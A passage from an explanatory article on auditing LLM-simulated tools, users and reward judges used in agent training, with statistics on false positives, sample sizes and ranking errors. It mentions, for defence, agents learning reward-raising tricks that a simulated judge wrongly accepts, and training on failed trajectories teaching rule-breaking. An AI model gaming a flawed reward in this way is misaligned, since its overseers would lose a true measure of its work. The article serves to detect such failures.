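For the lamp, the sequence might be to find the account, fetch the order, return the lamp and fetch the order again. The developer records where the two environments first disagree and whether the disagreement would affect the agent's next step. A different payment method would affect it, for example, but a different confirmation message probably wouldn't. The sequences should come from the agent in training, including its failed attempts, because a simulator that handles an expert's calls well may still handle a beginner's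 badly.

### Testing the reward

The developer can also use the replayed episodes to check whether the simulated reward is right. Each episode has a reward from the simulated environment and a true result from the real one, so the developer can count false positives and false negatives.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test like this with solutions written by GPT-4o. Their judge accepted 96.7% of the successful solutions when it read real tool responses and 91.3% when it read simulated ones. It accepted 12.5% of the failed solutions in both cases. Simulating the tools made the judge reject more successful solutions but not accept more failed ones. Most of its false positives would presumably have occurred with real tools too, so better simulated responses alone wouldn't prevent them.

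GPT-4o had not trained against this judge, so the result may be less favourable for an agent that has. Audits should therefore use episodes from the actual training run. If the real service can't be copied in full, the developer can build an executable version for a sample of tasks or have experts check the episodes by hand.

Suppose a developer picks 100 rewarded episodes at random, checks them carefully and finds no false positive. This doesn't show that there are none. If 3% of all rewarded episodes were false positives, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

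0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer can therefore conclude only that the false-positive rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 episodes without a false positive.

This 3% is a share of the *rewarded* episodes. The false positive rate *a* in the earlier formula for expected reward is a share of the *failed* episodes, and it can be much higher than 3%. Suppose 80% of all episodes earn a reward, 3% of those rewards are wrong, and every real success earns one. Then 2.4% of all episodes are rewarded failures, and 22.4% are failures overall, so *a* is about 11%. If only 20% of episodes earned a reward, the same 3% would give an *a* of less than 1%. A low share of wrong rewards in an audit is therefore less reassuring when the agent is strong.

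The audit also goes out of date because training changes the agent. If a trick appears in one of every thousand rewarded episodes, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. Training can later make the trick common, and the judge may also become less reliable as the agent improves. Developers should repeat the audit regularly and check extra episodes whenever the reward jumps or a new pattern of tool calls becomes common. They should count those extra episodes separately, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often tricks occur.

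### Testing the agent elsewhere

The next test puts the trained agent in front of a different simulated user and gives it real tools. Ideally, the developer trains two agents with different simulators and tests each with both. Bao and colleagues' results on τ²-bench's retail tasks show how to read such a comparison:

| Agent trained with | Tested with a clear user | Tested with 40% of sentences missing | Drop |
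|---|---|---|---|
| Clear user | 53.9% | 41.2% | 12.7 points |
| 40% of sentences missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | about 8 points |

The second agent did worse than the first with the clear user and no better with the unclear one. Its performance fell less when the user became unclear, but this is not evidence that it is more robust. Comparisons should use the agents' performance in the same test rather than the sizes of their drops.

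The timing of the test also matters. After four passes through the training tasks, Bao and colleagues' agents had advantages of 3.9 and 8.8 points with their own simulators, but after eight passes the advantage had reversed. A single test halfway through training would have been misleading about the final result.

Even several simulated users may share the same habits, so real people should take the user's place in some of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every type of task and includes easy and hard ones. The developer should report whether the agents rank in the same order in both. A small set can reveal only large differences. With 200 human conversations per agent and success rates around 60%, a study would reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points but could miss a smaller one.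 Reading the conversations can still reveal problems that the success rate doesn't show, such as an agent that fails whenever a user mistypes an address.

### How good is good enough

The required accuracy depends on what the developer wants to do with the simulator:

| Use | What has to be right | Most important test |
|---|---|---|
| Generating trajectories to filter and use for fine-tuning | the verdicts on the trajectories that the filter keeps | audit of the kept trajectories |
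| Early practice with tool formats | which calls the simulator accepts and rejects | valid and faulty calls compared with real code |
| Ranking agents | the order of the agents | the same ranking with real tools and with people |
| Supplying the final reward | the reward for everything the agent might learn to do | repeated audits of the reward during training |

Simulator errors do the least harm when the simulator is used to generate trajectories, because bad trajectories can still be discarded. GPT-4o solved 61% of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to test their judge. At that success rate, filtering solutions with the judge would reduce the share of failures from 39% to about 8%, while discarding about one in eleven good solutions. For fine-tuning, 8% may be acceptable. The Klear team found that removing programming trajectories that failed their tests made a negligible difference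 to an agent trained on about 66,000 examples. Even failed attempts can contain useful steps. Failed trajectories might do more harm in refund tasks, where they may teach the agent to break a rule.

The content of a simulator's responses matters less in early practice. Tang and colleagues argue that it matters little whether a weather tool reports the true temperature in Seattle, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and use the answer consistently. This is reasonable for a tool whose answers don't affect anything else. The simulator must still reject faulty calls, and ordinary code can check their format. Once the agent rarely makes formatting errors, there is little reason to keep using an inaccurate simulator.

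A simulator can rank agents correctly even if all its success rates are too high, provided the errors affect every agent about equally, but they may not. Suppose a judge accepts all real successes, but also 23% of one agent's failures and 49% of another's, the rates that Rosset and colleagues reported for two web agents. If the agents truly succeed 60% and 55% of the time, their measured success rates would be about 69% and 77%, so the worse agent would rank higher. A close ranking therefore needs confirmation with real tools, even if it is consistent in simulation.

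The final reward needs the most accuracy because training reinforces any mistake that raises it. Where possible, this reward should therefore come from checking the state of executable tools, even if a language model plays the customer. If a developer has to use a simulated reward, stopping training when audits show false positives increasing is safer than waiting for the reward to stop rising.

The tools also need different levels of accuracy. A lookup tool mainly has to agree with what the conversation has already established. A mistake in the description of a lamp may do no harm, but a mistake about whether the return period has ended is more serious because the agent's decision depends on it. But a lookup doesn't change the data, so the developer can check the response against the stored record and regenerate it if it's wrong.

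A tool that changes many records has to get every change right. If a simulator makes each change correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all the changes right in only 77% of calls that require five. To raise that to 99%, it would need to make each change correctly 99.8% of the time. None of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, including the fine-tuned one, came close to that accuracy. A tool that cancels an order, restocks the items, pays the refund and updates the customer's account should therefore be written in code rather than simulated.
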